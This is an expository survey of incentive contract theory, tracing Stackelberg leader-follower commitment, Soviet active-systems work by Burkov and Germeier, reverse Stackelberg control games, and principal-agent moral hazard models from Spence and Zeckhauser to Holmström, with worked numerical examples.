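# Incentive contracts between a leader who commits to payments and a follower who best-responds

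## The order of moves: a leader who commits and a follower who responds

An incentive contract is a rule, announced in advance, that ties what one party pays another to something the payer can observe, such as units sold or a deadline met. The principal offers the contract, and the agent works under it. Economists have studied such contracts using game theory since about 1970, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their part in that work. Computer scientists took up the subject later. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a survey, gives the example of a brand that hires a social media influencer to post about its product. The brand could pay a flat fee or a sum that grows with the number of views or purchases. A flat fee gives the influencer no monetary reason to put effort into the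 post.

In an incentive contract, the principal moves first by committing to a schedule of payments. The agent sees the schedule and then chooses the action that is best for him. Economists first analyzed this order of moves in a different problem, competition between two firms.

### Stackelberg's two firms

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* in 1934; an English translation, *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, appeared in 2011. Economists of his day largely agreed about how markets with very many sellers or only one seller work, but they disagreed about the cases in between. Stackelberg proposed that each of two rival firms can take one of two positions. A dependent firm takes its rival's output as given and adjusts to it. An independent firm works out how its rival will adjust and sets its own output accordingly.

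In a simple example, taking the independent position raises a firm's profit from 16 to 18. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. A firm whose rival makes *q* units earns most by making (12 − *q*)/2. When both firms adjust in this way, they settle at 4 units each, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead moves first and makes *x* units, the other will make (12 − *x*)/2. The price will then also be (12 − *x*)/2, so the first firm will earn *x*(12 − *x*)/2, which is largest at *x* = 6. The follower then makes 3 units, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

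Both firms want to lead. If each makes 6 units, expecting the other to follow, the price falls to zero. Stackelberg held that such markets rarely reach a stable outcome, which Egbert, Sedlarski and Todorov (2021), in *Foundations of contemporary economics*, treat as the core of his theory. Heertje (1996), in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*, compared the analysis with modern game theory and concluded that in a dynamic game the firms end up at the simultaneous outcome, which is 4 units each in the example.

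In contracts there is usually little doubt about who leads, because the party who pays usually drafts the offer and the other party sees it before he starts work. The leader's reasoning carries over from Stackelberg. For each offer she might make, she predicts the follower's *best response*, the action that gives him the most, and she picks the offer that gives her the most once he responds.

### What commitment is worth

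The standard illustration is a game in which the leader chooses one of two rows and the follower chooses one of two columns. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses it in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016). The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader plays U, because U gives her one unit more than D whichever column the follower picks. He can predict this and plays L, so the leader gets 1.

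Suppose instead that she can commit to D before he moves. He then prefers R, which gives him 1 where L gives him 0, and she gets 2. She does better by committing to a row that is worse for her against either column. The gain comes entirely from the change in his behaviour, so the commitment must be real. If she merely says that she will play D, she will want to switch to U once he has chosen, so he will expect the switch and play L. Conitzer requires that the leader be unable to back out and that the follower see what she committed to before he acts.

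She can do better still by committing to a lottery over her rows. Suppose she plays U with probability *p* and D otherwise. The follower then expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so he is willing to play R as long as *p* is at most one half. When he plays R, her average payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. With *p* = 0.49, he strictly prefers R and she gets 2.49. With *p* exactly one half, she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. He must know the probabilities but not see which row is drawn before he moves, because he would play L if he saw U.

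Committing to a single action can also hurt the leader. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, a player who commits to Rock loses to Paper. Committing to the best available lottery over actions does not hurt her if ties go her way, because she can always commit to what she would have played in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where each party best-responds to the other. The follower's equilibrium choice is then still a best response, so she does at least as well as in that equilibrium. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved a related result without assuming that ties go her way. They showed that the range of payoffs the leader may get by committing is, taken as a whole, at least as good as the range open to her in simultaneous play.

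### From announcing an action to announcing a payment

The leader can also get the follower to play R by playing U and promising him a payment of 1 if he chooses R. R then gives him 0 + 1, the same as L, so he is indifferent. If he breaks the tie in her favor, she receives 3 and pays him 1, which leaves her 2, as much as she got by committing to D.

What she has to bind herself to is different, though. The payment depends on his column and not on her row, so U remains her better row and she needs no help to stick to it. Only the promise itself needs enforcing, because once he has played R she would rather keep the money. A court can often do that. (Whether both parties might later agree to rewrite the contract is a problem that economists took up in earnest around 1990.)

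In this game, promising a payment doesn't help a leader who can already commit to a lottery. If she plays U with probability *p* above one half, she must pay 2*p* − 1 to keep him at R, which leaves her 3 − *p*, less than 2.5. But if row D is removed, she has only one action, so committing to an action is useless. He plays L and she gets 1, whereas promising a payment still gets her 2. Most principals are in this position, such as a brand that can motivate an influencer only with money.

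More general results agree with the example. *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games* (2015) studies games that run forever and reward each player with a long-run average. It proves that a leader who can commit and also make payments does at least as well as one who can only commit, who in turn does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium. In some games, all three payoffs differ. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) gives an example in which the follower picks a path through a network and being able to add payments raises the leader's payoff.

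In his survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Novikov, a Russian control theorist, writes that the game in which the leader announces an action goes back to Stackelberg, and that the Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier formulated it rigorously. In Germeier's next game, published in 1971, the leader announces a function of the follower's choice, such as a promise to pay 1 for R and 0 for L. Some later papers, including *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (2014), call games of this second type "inverse Stackelberg" games.

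### The parts of the model

In the game above, the leader could see which column the follower chose and pay for it directly. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) describes the case where she can't see the choice as harder and more realistic. The principal (the leader) then sees only a result, which depends on both the agent's (the follower's) action and chance. Dütting and colleagues illustrate every part of the model with a small example in which the agent has three possible actions and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

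| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of a result worth 0 | Chance of a result worth 1 | Chance of a result worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The *cost* of an action is the money value of what the agent gives up by taking it, such as time, effort or fuel. A *contract* here is a list of payments, one for each result. If an action has cost *c*, expected payment *T* and a result with expected worth *R*, the agent's payoff is *T* − *c* and the principal's is *R* − *T*. These add up to *R* − *c*. The contract divides this total between them and also affects its size, because it influences which action the agent picks.

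Suppose the principal pays the agent 0, 1 and 3 for the three results. Action 1 earns him nothing and costs him nothing. Action 2 earns him an expected payment of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which leaves him 1 after his cost. Action 3 earns him 8/3 in expectation and leaves him 2/3. He therefore takes action 2, which is worth 4 to the principal on average. After paying him an average of 2, she keeps 2.

A contract *induces* an action if that action is a best response to it, which means that two constraints hold. The agent must gain nothing by switching to any other action (the *incentive constraint*), and he must do at least as well as he would by refusing the contract, which in this example gives him zero (the *participation constraint*).

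Many papers also assume *limited liability*, which means that money flows only from principal to agent, so no payment in the list is negative and the agent never pays a fine. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) calls this assumption common in contract theory. It is plausible because few employees could pay a large sum after a bad year. If the agent also has an action that costs nothing, limited liability guarantees that the participation constraint holds, since the agent can accept the contract, take that action, and lose nothing.

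The formula *T* − *c* also assumes that the agent cares only about the average payment. Such an agent is *risk-neutral*, so he is indifferent between 5 for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. A *risk-averse* agent prefers the certain 5 and might accept 4 to avoid the toss. His formula must replace the expected payment with the expected value of what the money is worth to him, and a payment that varies with luck becomes an expensive way to reward him.

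### When the agent is indifferent

If the principal in the example instead offers 3 for the best result and nothing for the other two, action 2 gives the agent 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and action 3 gives him 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. He is indifferent between them, but the principal prefers action 3, which leaves her with 3.5 rather than 2.5. Calculating what the contract is worth to her therefore requires a *tie-breaking rule*.

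The usual assumption is that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The same assumption is part of the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines as a best commitment by the leader and a best response by the follower, with ties broken in the leader's favour. According to Novikov, it is called the benevolence hypothesis in the Russian literature, and authors who distrust it instead judge a scheme by whichever of the agent's best responses is worst for the principal.

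Very little in this model depends on the agent being benevolent, in the sense of breaking ties in the principal's favour, because a small bonus has the same effect. Suppose the principal takes any contract and moves each payment a small fraction *ε* of the way from its current level towards the full value of the result. The agent's payoff from an action changes from *T* − *c* to (*T* − *c*) + *ε*(*R* − *T*). The added term is *ε* times the principal's own payoff from that action under the old contract. Among actions that used to tie, the agent now strictly prefers the one that the principal prefers, and if *ε* is small enough, actions that were worse for him remain worse. With *ε* = 0.01, the payments in the example become 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent takes action 3, which now gives him 0.535, compared with 0.525 from action 2. The principal keeps 3.465, one per cent less than the 3.5 she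 would have had from a benevolent agent.

She can shrink the bonus further and come as close to 3.5 as she likes. Without the favourable rule, no contract is exactly the best, because for every bonus that works there is a smaller one that also works. The lottery in the earlier game behaves the same way, with 2.49 and 2.499 approaching 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir found that this is typical of commitment games. Unless the payoffs line up in a special way, the leader's range of possible payoffs shrinks to a single number, which does not depend on how ties are treated. The argument requires an agent who notices a difference of 0.01 and acts on it, which is harder to assume of a real person than of an agent in a model. The matter is less simple with several agents, and *Multi-Agent Contract Design* replaces the usual rule with a contract that recommends an action to each agent.

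### Two questions

Much of the work since 1970 goes back to two questions about a principal who wants the agent to take a particular action. Can any contract induce that action? If so, what is the least she can pay, in expectation, to induce it?

When the leader can see the action, as with column R, she can induce any action with a large enough payment, and the minimum is what the agent would lose by choosing it. When she sees only results, she cannot raise the reward for one action without also raising it for every other action that might lead to the same result. The minimum payment may then be well above the agent's cost, and for some actions no contract may work. In either case, she subtracts the minimum payment for each action she can induce from the expected value of its result, and chooses the action with the largest difference.

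## Paying for an action that can be seen, 1969 to 1982

When the principal can see what the agent does, she can pay for the action itself. Suppose an agent can do any amount of work *y*, which costs him *y*² and brings the principal an income of 10*y*. She wants 5 units. They cost him 25, so that is the least he will accept for them if refusing leaves him with zero. If she offers 25 for 5 units and nothing for any other amount, doing 5 units leaves him with zero, and doing any other amount leaves him with −*y*², which is at most zero. Five units is therefore a best response.

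By the same reasoning, the minimum payment for any amount *y* is *y*², and she keeps 10*y* − *y*². This is largest at *y* = 5, where she keeps 25. If the agent could earn 4 elsewhere, she would have to add 4 to every minimum payment. She would then pay 29 and keep 21, but she would still want 5 units. In general, the minimum payment for a visible action is the agent's cost plus his outside option, which Novikov calls the *cost compensation principle*.

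No contract could leave the principal more than 25, because the two parties together gain 10*y* − *y*², which never exceeds 25, and the agent will not accept less than zero. The principal therefore reaches the *first best*, the outcome available when the parties can see the action and write it into the contract. The agent receives no *rent*, which is any payment beyond his cost and his outside option.

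Many employers pay a fixed rate per unit instead. At a rate of *b*, the agent works until one more unit would cost him *b*, which happens at *y* = *b*/2. The principal keeps (10 − *b*)*b*/2, which is largest at *b* = 5. He then does 2.5 units for 12.5, and she keeps 12.5, half of what she could have had. To get 5 units this way, she must pay 10 per unit, or 50 in total, which is all her income. The rate must cover his cost for the last unit, and she pays the same rate for the earlier units, although they cost him less.

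She can avoid this expense and still pay by the unit if she pays nothing for the first 2.5 units and 10 for each unit after that.

| Contract | Work done | Payment | Agent's cost | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for exactly 5 units | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 per unit | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 per unit | 5 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 per unit after the first 2.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The first and last contracts cost the principal the same, but the last penalises a small shortfall much less. An agent who stops at 4.9 units earns 24 under the last and nothing under the first. Both contracts leave him indifferent between producing 5 units and not working, so both rely on favourable tie-breaking or a small bonus. Novikov also describes a scheme that refunds the agent's cost whatever he does. It makes him indifferent between all amounts of work, so the principal depends on his goodwill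 to choose the amount the principal wants.

### Burkov and Germeier

Two groups in Moscow worked on such problems from the late 1960s. In 1969, Vladimir Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences introduced the idea of an *active system*, an organization in which a governing body plans the work of subordinates who have their own goals. Control theory had mostly dealt with machines, but subordinates can get an easier plan by misreporting their capacity.

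Burkov's first result concerned such misreporting. Suppose the agent's cost is either *y*² or 2*y*² and only he knows which. The principal asks him, requests the amount that is best for her at the cost he reports, and reimburses that cost. She requests 5 units and pays 25 if he reports *y*², and requests 2.5 units and pays 12.5 if he reports 2*y*². An agent whose true cost is *y*² makes no profit if he reports it truthfully, but he gains 6.25 by reporting 2*y*², because he is paid 12.5 for work that costs him 6.25.

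Burkov's *fair play principle* removes the agent's reason to lie. The principal fixes a menu of plans that does not depend on the report, and assigns the agent the plan that is best for him if his report is true. In the example, she can raise the payment for 5 units to 31.25. The low-cost agent then gains 6.25 from either plan, so lying does not benefit him, and the high-cost agent still prefers 2.5 units. Novikov writes that with a single agent, some fair play procedure is always at least as good for the principal as any other planning procedure. For several agents, the school has proved this only for particular classes of procedure.

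Germeier, at the Computing Center of the Academy of Sciences, studied the more general game in which the leader announces how she will respond to each of the follower's possible choices. She can respond with a payment or any other action that affects him. Germeier's 1971 theorem gives the highest payoff the leader can guarantee herself.

An example from *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* shows how the theorem works. The leader and the follower each pick a number between −1 and 1. The follower's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the leader's payoff is her number minus his. If she commits to a fixed number, he picks 1 whatever it is, so her best choice is also 1, which gives her 0.

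With a rule she can do better, and Germeier's theorem finds out how much better in three steps.

1. Find the *punishment level*, the most the follower can secure if the leader answers every choice in the way that hurts him most. Here her harshest answer is always −1. His best choice against it is 1, so the punishment level is 0.
2. List the outcomes that give the follower strictly more than the punishment level, and find the best of them for the leader. Here the sum of the numbers must exceed 0. If she picks 1 and he picks a number just above −1, her payoff is just below 2.
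3. Find what she can get by using punishment only to confine him to the choices that are best for him under punishment. Here the only such choice is 1, and her best answer to it gives her 0.

The leader's guaranteed result is the larger of the values from steps 2 and 3, which here is 2. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the payoffs of the leader and the follower, and let *L* be the punishment level. Let *K* be the least upper bound of *f*₁ over all outcomes with *f*₂ > *L*. Let *M* be the leader's payoff when the follower picks, among his best choices under punishment, the one that is worst for her, and she then responds with the action that is best for her. Her guaranteed result is max{*K*, *M*}.

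She can get close to 2 by announcing that she will pick 1 if he picks −0.99 and −1 if he picks anything else. He gets 0.01 by complying and at most 0 otherwise, and she gets 1.99. She cannot push him below the punishment level, because he can always make the choice that guarantees it.

Cost compensation is a special case. In the work example, the harshest thing the principal can do is pay nothing, in which case the agent does nothing and gets 0. He strictly prefers any outcome in which the payment exceeds his cost, *y*². Among these outcomes, the principal's profit can come arbitrarily close to 25 but cannot reach it.

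### Guaranteed results and favourable ties

Germeier's guaranteed result assumes that an indifferent follower picks the action that is worst for the leader, whereas Burkov's school usually assumes that he picks the one that is best for her. In the numerical game, a leader who trusts the follower can ask for exactly −1. He then gets 0 whether he complies or picks 1 and takes the punishment, but she gets 2 if he complies and −2 if he doesn't. By asking for −0.99, she gives up 0.01 and removes the risk that he won't comply.

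The two assumptions can lead to very different values when no such small adjustment exists. In the two-by-two game of the previous section, the follower's punishment level is 0 in both columns. The leader's best outcome is U, R, which gives her 3 and him 0. If he breaks ties in her favour, she can get it by answering R with U and L with D. If she must guarantee her result, she can rely only on outcomes that give him more than 0, and the best of these gives her 2. If she can also pay him, promising 0.01 for R raises her guaranteed result to 2.99.

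### Forcing contracts

Economists studying insurance reached the same kind of contract in the same year. Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, considered a person who can invest in reducing a risk, for example by fireproofing his home. The insurer breaks even and designs the policy in the customer's interest. If the insurer can see the investment, she can make him choose the right one by threatening a large enough penalty for any other.

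Suppose a fire would cost a homeowner 100, and fireproofing costs 3 and cuts the chance of a fire from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The insurer offers full cover for a premium of 2 if the homeowner fireproofs the house. The homeowner then pays 5 in all and bears no risk. If the insurer could not check, the homeowner would take the full cover and skip the fireproofing, and the insurer would pay out 10 on average for a premium of 2.

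The threat in the policy's condition controls his behaviour, so the rest of the policy can protect him completely against bad luck. Without the condition, these two aims would conflict. Spence and Zeckhauser also showed that an insurer who sees only the luck, and not the investment, can do equally well in this model. For instance, an insurer who paid a farmer according to rainfall would protect him from drought and still leave him the full benefit of his own work.

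In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström used the term *forcing contract* for a contract that penalizes every action except the right one. He noted that such a contract achieves the first best, then turned to the case in which the principal cannot see the action.

Novikov, a member of Burkov's school, judges that the economists and Germeier worked in parallel. The economists treated the case of a visible action briefly before moving on to harder problems, while Germeier proved a general theorem about the value of the game. An English translation of Germeier's book appeared in 1986, but Novikov says the contract theory literature does not cite it.

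### Reverse Stackelberg games

Engineers who design control systems took up the problem around 1980. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, called it the "reversed Stackelberg problem" because the leader announces her strategy first but acts last. They saw that she could threaten to punish every choice but one. But a severe punishment may also hurt her, and then the follower may not believe the threat. In the game with numbers, for example, the leader has promised to answer with −1 if the follower picks 1, which gives her −2, although answering with 1 would give her 0.

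Ho and colleagues looked for a milder rule, in which the leader's answer changes in proportion to the follower's deviation from what she wants. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, work through an example. The leader picks *u* and the follower picks *v*, and each wants to keep a cost low:

- the leader's cost is (*v* − 5)² + *u*²;
- the follower's cost is *u*² + *v*² − *uv*.

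The leader would like *u* = 0 and *v* = 5, where her cost is zero. If she commits to *u* = 0, however, the follower picks *v* = 0. The best number she can commit to is *u* = 2. The follower then picks *v* = 1, and her cost is 20.

Now suppose she announces the rule *u* = *k*(*v* − 5). If he picks 5, she picks 0, as she wants. She must choose *k* so that 5 is his best choice. A small increase in *v* from 5 raises his cost directly at a rate of 2*v* − *u* = 10. It also raises *u* at a rate of *k*, which changes his cost at a rate of *k*(2*u* − *v*) = −5*k*. The two effects cancel when *k* = 2. Under the rule *u* = 2*v* − 10, his cost is 3(*v* − 5)² + 25, which is smallest at *v* = 5. If he picks 4, she picks −2. This raises his cost from 25 to 28 and hers from 0 to 5, so near the target the threat is much easier to believe than an all-or-nothing punishment.

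Mathematicians call such a straight-line rule *affine*. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no rule works if the leader's action has no effect on the follower. Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, used geometry to study when such a rule exists, and Basar (1984) proved that an optimal affine rule exists when the follower's cost is strictly convex in both players' decisions. Strict convexity means, roughly, that his cost curves upward in every direction. The leader can then draw a straight line through her preferred outcome that just touches the follower's cost contour there, and his cost is higher at every other point on the line.

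The follower's cost in the example is 25, compared with 3 when the leader could only commit to a number. If he could refuse to take part at no cost, he would. Groot and colleagues note that this literature usually leaves out the participation constraint, which in contract theory would exclude such a rule. An affine payment can satisfy the constraint. In the work example, 25 + 10(*y* − 5) induces 5 units and exactly covers the agent's cost. It would also fine him for doing less than 2.5 units, so the contract in the table pays nothing up to that point.

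Ho and colleagues applied the method to a regulated electricity company that wants its customers to use its full capacity. The price of the last unit must equal what that unit is worth to the customer, and the total bill must equal what the regulator allows. A unit price plus a fixed charge can meet both conditions. *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) continued this line of work.

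Later engineers extended the affine rule to systems that change over time. In *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), the follower is a factory controller that an attacker has taken over. The leader is another controller, which learns a rule that steers the compromised one back towards the factory's goals. The method doesn't need a model of how the plant behaves, but it does require knowledge of the compromised controller's strategy.

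### Fixed payment rules in 2026

*Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2026) points out that the work of the 1980s usually took the desired behaviour as given and ignored what the payments cost the leader. In the paper's model, the leader bears that cost and sets a payment rule that stays fixed for a long time. The Swiss electricity grid operator uses such a rule to pay power plants and local networks for helping to stabilize the voltage, at rates that depend on the voltage at that moment.

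The leader in the model pays a price per unit of the follower's input, and the price rises with the system's distance from its target. The follower considers only his immediate profit. In one example, the system loses 60 per cent of its level each period without his input, and the target level is 1. If the leader pays nothing, the level falls to zero and her cost is 1 per period. Under the best long-run rule, the level settles at about 0.58, because closing the rest of the gap would cost her more than it is worth. Her cost, including payments, falls to about 0.42.

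Matt and colleagues found that, for a system with a single variable, the best long-run price usually does not depend on the follower's cost. The same is true of the piece rate in the work example. If the agent's cost is *ry*², a rate of *b* leads the agent to produce *b*/(2*r*) units and gives the principal a profit of (10 − *b*)*b*/(2*r*). A higher *r* reduces this profit by the same proportion at every rate, so the best rate is always 5. In both cases, the follower keeps half of each payment as rent. A price per unit therefore costs the principal more than cost compensation, but the principal can set it without knowing *r*.

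### What the principal must know and be able to do

Cost compensation is much more sensitive to mistakes about the agent's cost. If his true cost is 1.01*y*² rather than *y*², 5 units cost him 25.25, so he turns down the offer of 25 and the principal gets nothing. If she offers more to be safe, she pays rent to an agent who would have accepted less.

Researchers in Burkov's school tried to measure these costs by asking workers how many hours they would work at different wages. Novikov reports that a survey in and around Moscow between 1999 and 2001 produced 406 usable questionnaires. The lower part of the estimated cost curve was close to a parabola, like *y*² in the example. A later edition of the work added an online survey with more than 5,500 responses. Personal characteristics barely helped predict how a worker's hours would respond to pay, so an employer could not easily guess an individual's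 cost. In the researchers' examples, paying everyone the same rate cost 16 to 30 per cent more than setting a rate for each person. Workers' answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they would do for actual pay.

A principal can also learn the agent's costs from his behaviour. Ratliff, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation*, designed a procedure in which an electricity company offers a household a series of payment schedules and updates its estimate of the household's preferences after each response. If those preferences follow a polynomial and some technical conditions hold, the company can work them out exactly after a limited number of rounds. The procedure assumes that the household never thinks ahead. One that did might respond weakly to early offers to get better ones later.

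The principal must also be able to refuse payment when the agent does something else. This threat is more credible than most because refusing saves her money. It is less credible if she needs the agent to hand over what he has made. Suppose he makes 4 units at a cost of 16 and offers them to her for 30. They are worth 40 to her, so she is tempted to buy them despite the contract. If he expects her to give in, he will prefer making 4 units to making 5 for 25.

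Finally, she must see the action, and she must be able to prove what she saw if a court is to enforce the contract. Holmström thought full observation was generally impossible or too expensive. An insurer can inspect a fireproofed house, but she cannot watch how carefully a customer drives (an example from Spence and Zeckhauser). She sees only whether he has an accident.

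## Paying for results when the action is hidden, 1971 to 1979

An insurer who cannot check whether a homeowner has fireproofed his house can still make a fire expensive for him. In the earlier example, fireproofing costs 3 and cuts the chance of losing 100 from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose the homeowner must bear the first 37.5 of any loss himself. Fireproofing then saves him 8 per cent of 37.5 on average, which is exactly what it costs. (A risk-averse homeowner would usually fireproof for a slightly smaller deductible.)

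The insurer breaks even at a premium of 1.25, so the homeowner's average cost is 3 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 5, the same as under the policy that required fireproofing. But he now has a 2 per cent chance of losing 37.5, and a risk-averse person would pay to avoid that risk.

Spence and Zeckhauser derived this trade-off in general form. If the insurer sees only the result, the customer's final wealth must on the whole rise with that result, or he will spend nothing on improving it. The insurer therefore cannot protect him as fully as she otherwise could. An employer faces the same problem with a salesman. A salesman on commission bears the risk of a bad season, and the employer must pay him more on average to accept it.

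Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, called the choice of the best payment schedule "the principal's problem". He found many cases in which motivating the agent does not conflict with sharing risk efficiently. In his model, the agent cares only about his fee, not about which action he takes, so the two parties disagree only about how much risk to run. When the agent dislikes effort, they agree much less often.

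### Selling the project to the agent

A risk-neutral agent needs no insurance, so the principal can sell him the whole project. In the three-action example of the first section, action 3 costs the agent 2 and produces a result worth 6 on average. Suppose he pays the principal 4 in advance and keeps the result. Action 3 then leaves him with 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 on average, while action 2 leaves him with −1 and action 1 with −4. He is willing to buy the project and take action 3, and she receives 4 for certain, compared with at most 3.5 under limited liability.

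Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that selling the project to a risk-neutral agent for a fixed price can leave both parties at least as well off as any other contract, even one based on the agent's action. If the price equals what the principal would keep on average under the other contract, she receives the same amount without any risk. The agent can still take the same action for the same average payoff, and he may find a better one. Seeing the action would therefore gain them nothing.

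The buyer bears all the risk. In the example he pays 4 and, one time in six, gets back only 1. A risk-averse agent would not pay the full 4, and an agent without savings could not pay it. Research in the 1970s concentrated on risk aversion.

### The principal's problem

Mirrlees (1976), in *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization*, studied payment schedules for performance that the principal observes imperfectly. He treated the agent as choosing directly among probability distributions over results, whereas earlier work had tracked how effort and luck combine to produce a result. Holmström credits him with this simplification, which made such problems much easier to solve.

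Let *x* be the result, *s*(*x*) the payment for it, and *f*(*x*|*a*) the probability (or density) of *x* when the agent's effort is *a*. Let *u*(*s*) be what the payment is worth to the agent and *c*(*a*) the cost of effort, both in units of utility. The principal is risk-neutral and chooses a schedule *s* and an effort *a* to maximize

E[*x* − *s*(*x*) | *a*]

subject to two constraints:

- participation: E[*u*(*s*(*x*)) | *a*] − *c*(*a*) ≥ *U*, where *U* is the agent's utility if he refuses;
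- incentive: E[*u*(*s*(*x*)) | *a*] − *c*(*a*) ≥ E[*u*(*s*(*x*)) | *a*′] − *c*(*a*′) for every other effort *a*′.

Without the incentive constraint, she would pay a risk-averse agent a flat wage, which protects him completely.

### The rule for pay

Suppose first that the agent can only work hard (H) or slack (L), and that the principal wants him to work hard. Making him slightly better off at one result *x* costs her 1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) in money per unit of utility, where *u*′ is the utility he gets from one more unit of money. She pays this extra money with probability *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), because he will be working hard.

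The change helps her in two ways. It makes the contract more attractive to him by *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), so she can pay him a little less elsewhere. It also makes hard work more attractive relative to slacking, by *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*). Let λ and μ be the value to her of one unit of each improvement. Under the best contract, the cost and the benefit balance at every result:

*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) + μ[*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)].

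Dividing by *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) gives the rule for pay:

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)].

The left side rises with pay, because a risk-averse agent values extra money less the more he has. The right side rises with the *likelihood ratio* *f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*), which is how much more probable the result is under hard work than under slacking. The agent therefore gets a bonus for results that hard work makes more likely and a deduction for results that slacking makes more likely. Stronger evidence means a larger adjustment. The rule does not include the result's value to the principal.

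In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls it surprising that the principal pays as if she were a statistician trying to work out what the agent did, although she already knows that a rational agent will work hard under the contract she offered.

The rule can require lower pay for a better result, as it does with the probabilities in Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993). The payments in the last column assume that *u*(*s*) is the square root of *s*, that hard work lowers the agent's utility by 1 and slacking doesn't lower it, and that refusing gives him 3.

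| Result | Chance if he works hard | Chance if he slacks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.6 |

The middle result is four times as likely if the agent slacks as if he works, so the principal pays by far the least for it. The average payment is 16.8. If she could see his effort, a flat payment of 16 would be enough, so the hidden action costs her an extra 0.8 on average.

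Few employers pay less for better results. If a middle result paid less than a low one, an agent who could destroy output would turn the middle result into the low one. Economists often assume the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that better results always have higher likelihood ratios. With this property, pay in the two-effort model never falls as the result improves.

### Replacing many constraints with one

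When the agent can choose any level of effort, there is one incentive constraint for each alternative. Spence and Zeckhauser, Ross and Holmström all replaced them with a single equation, which requires that a tiny change in effort neither help nor hurt the agent:

∫*u*(*s*(*x*)) *f*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*|*a*) d*x* = *c*′(*a*).

Here *f*<sub>*a*</sub> is the rate at which the density of *x* changes with effort. This substitution is the *first-order approach*. The same balancing of costs and benefits then gives

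1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ*f*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*|*a*)/*f*(*x*|*a*).

The ratio *f*<sub>*a*</sub>/*f* is the proportional change in the probability of *x* per unit of extra effort, and it serves as the likelihood ratio. Holmström proved that μ is positive if more effort shifts results upwards, so the agent always bears some risk and the principal would like him to work harder than he does.

### The repairman

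Holmström illustrated the rule with a repairman whose effort *a* affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The running time *x* follows an exponential distribution with mean *a*, and each unit of time is worth 1 to the principal. The repairman's utility is 2√*s* − *a*².

For this utility function, 1/*u*′ is √*s*, and for the exponential distribution *f*<sub>*a*</sub>/*f* is (*x* − *a*)/*a*². The rule therefore makes √*s* a straight line in *x*:

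√*s* = λ + μ(*x* − *a*)/*a*².

One more unit of effort lengthens the average running time by 1, which raises his expected utility from pay by 2μ/*a*². It also raises his disutility of effort by 2*a*. The two are equal when μ = *a*³, so √*s* = λ + *a*(*x* − *a*).

Holmström did not fix the repairman's outside option. He gave the repairman's utility a weight of λ = ½ and maximized the principal's profit plus that weighted utility. With pay as above, the sum equals *a* − *a*⁴ − λ*a*² + λ², and it is largest where 4*a*³ + 2λ*a* = 1. With λ = ½ the solution is *a* = ½, and the payment is

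*s*(*x*) = (¼ + *x*/2)².

If the machine fails at once, he gets 1/16. If it runs for the expected time of ½, he gets ¼, and if it runs for 1, he gets 9/16. The deductions are small because early failures are common even when he works as intended, so they are weak evidence of his effort, and penalizing them would expose him to a lot of risk. Under this schedule, effort *a* gives him ½ + *a* − *a*², which is largest at ½.

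If the principal could see the agent's effort, the same weight would lead to a flat payment of ¼ and an effort of 1. The weighted sum would be ¾, compared with 9/16 when effort is hidden.

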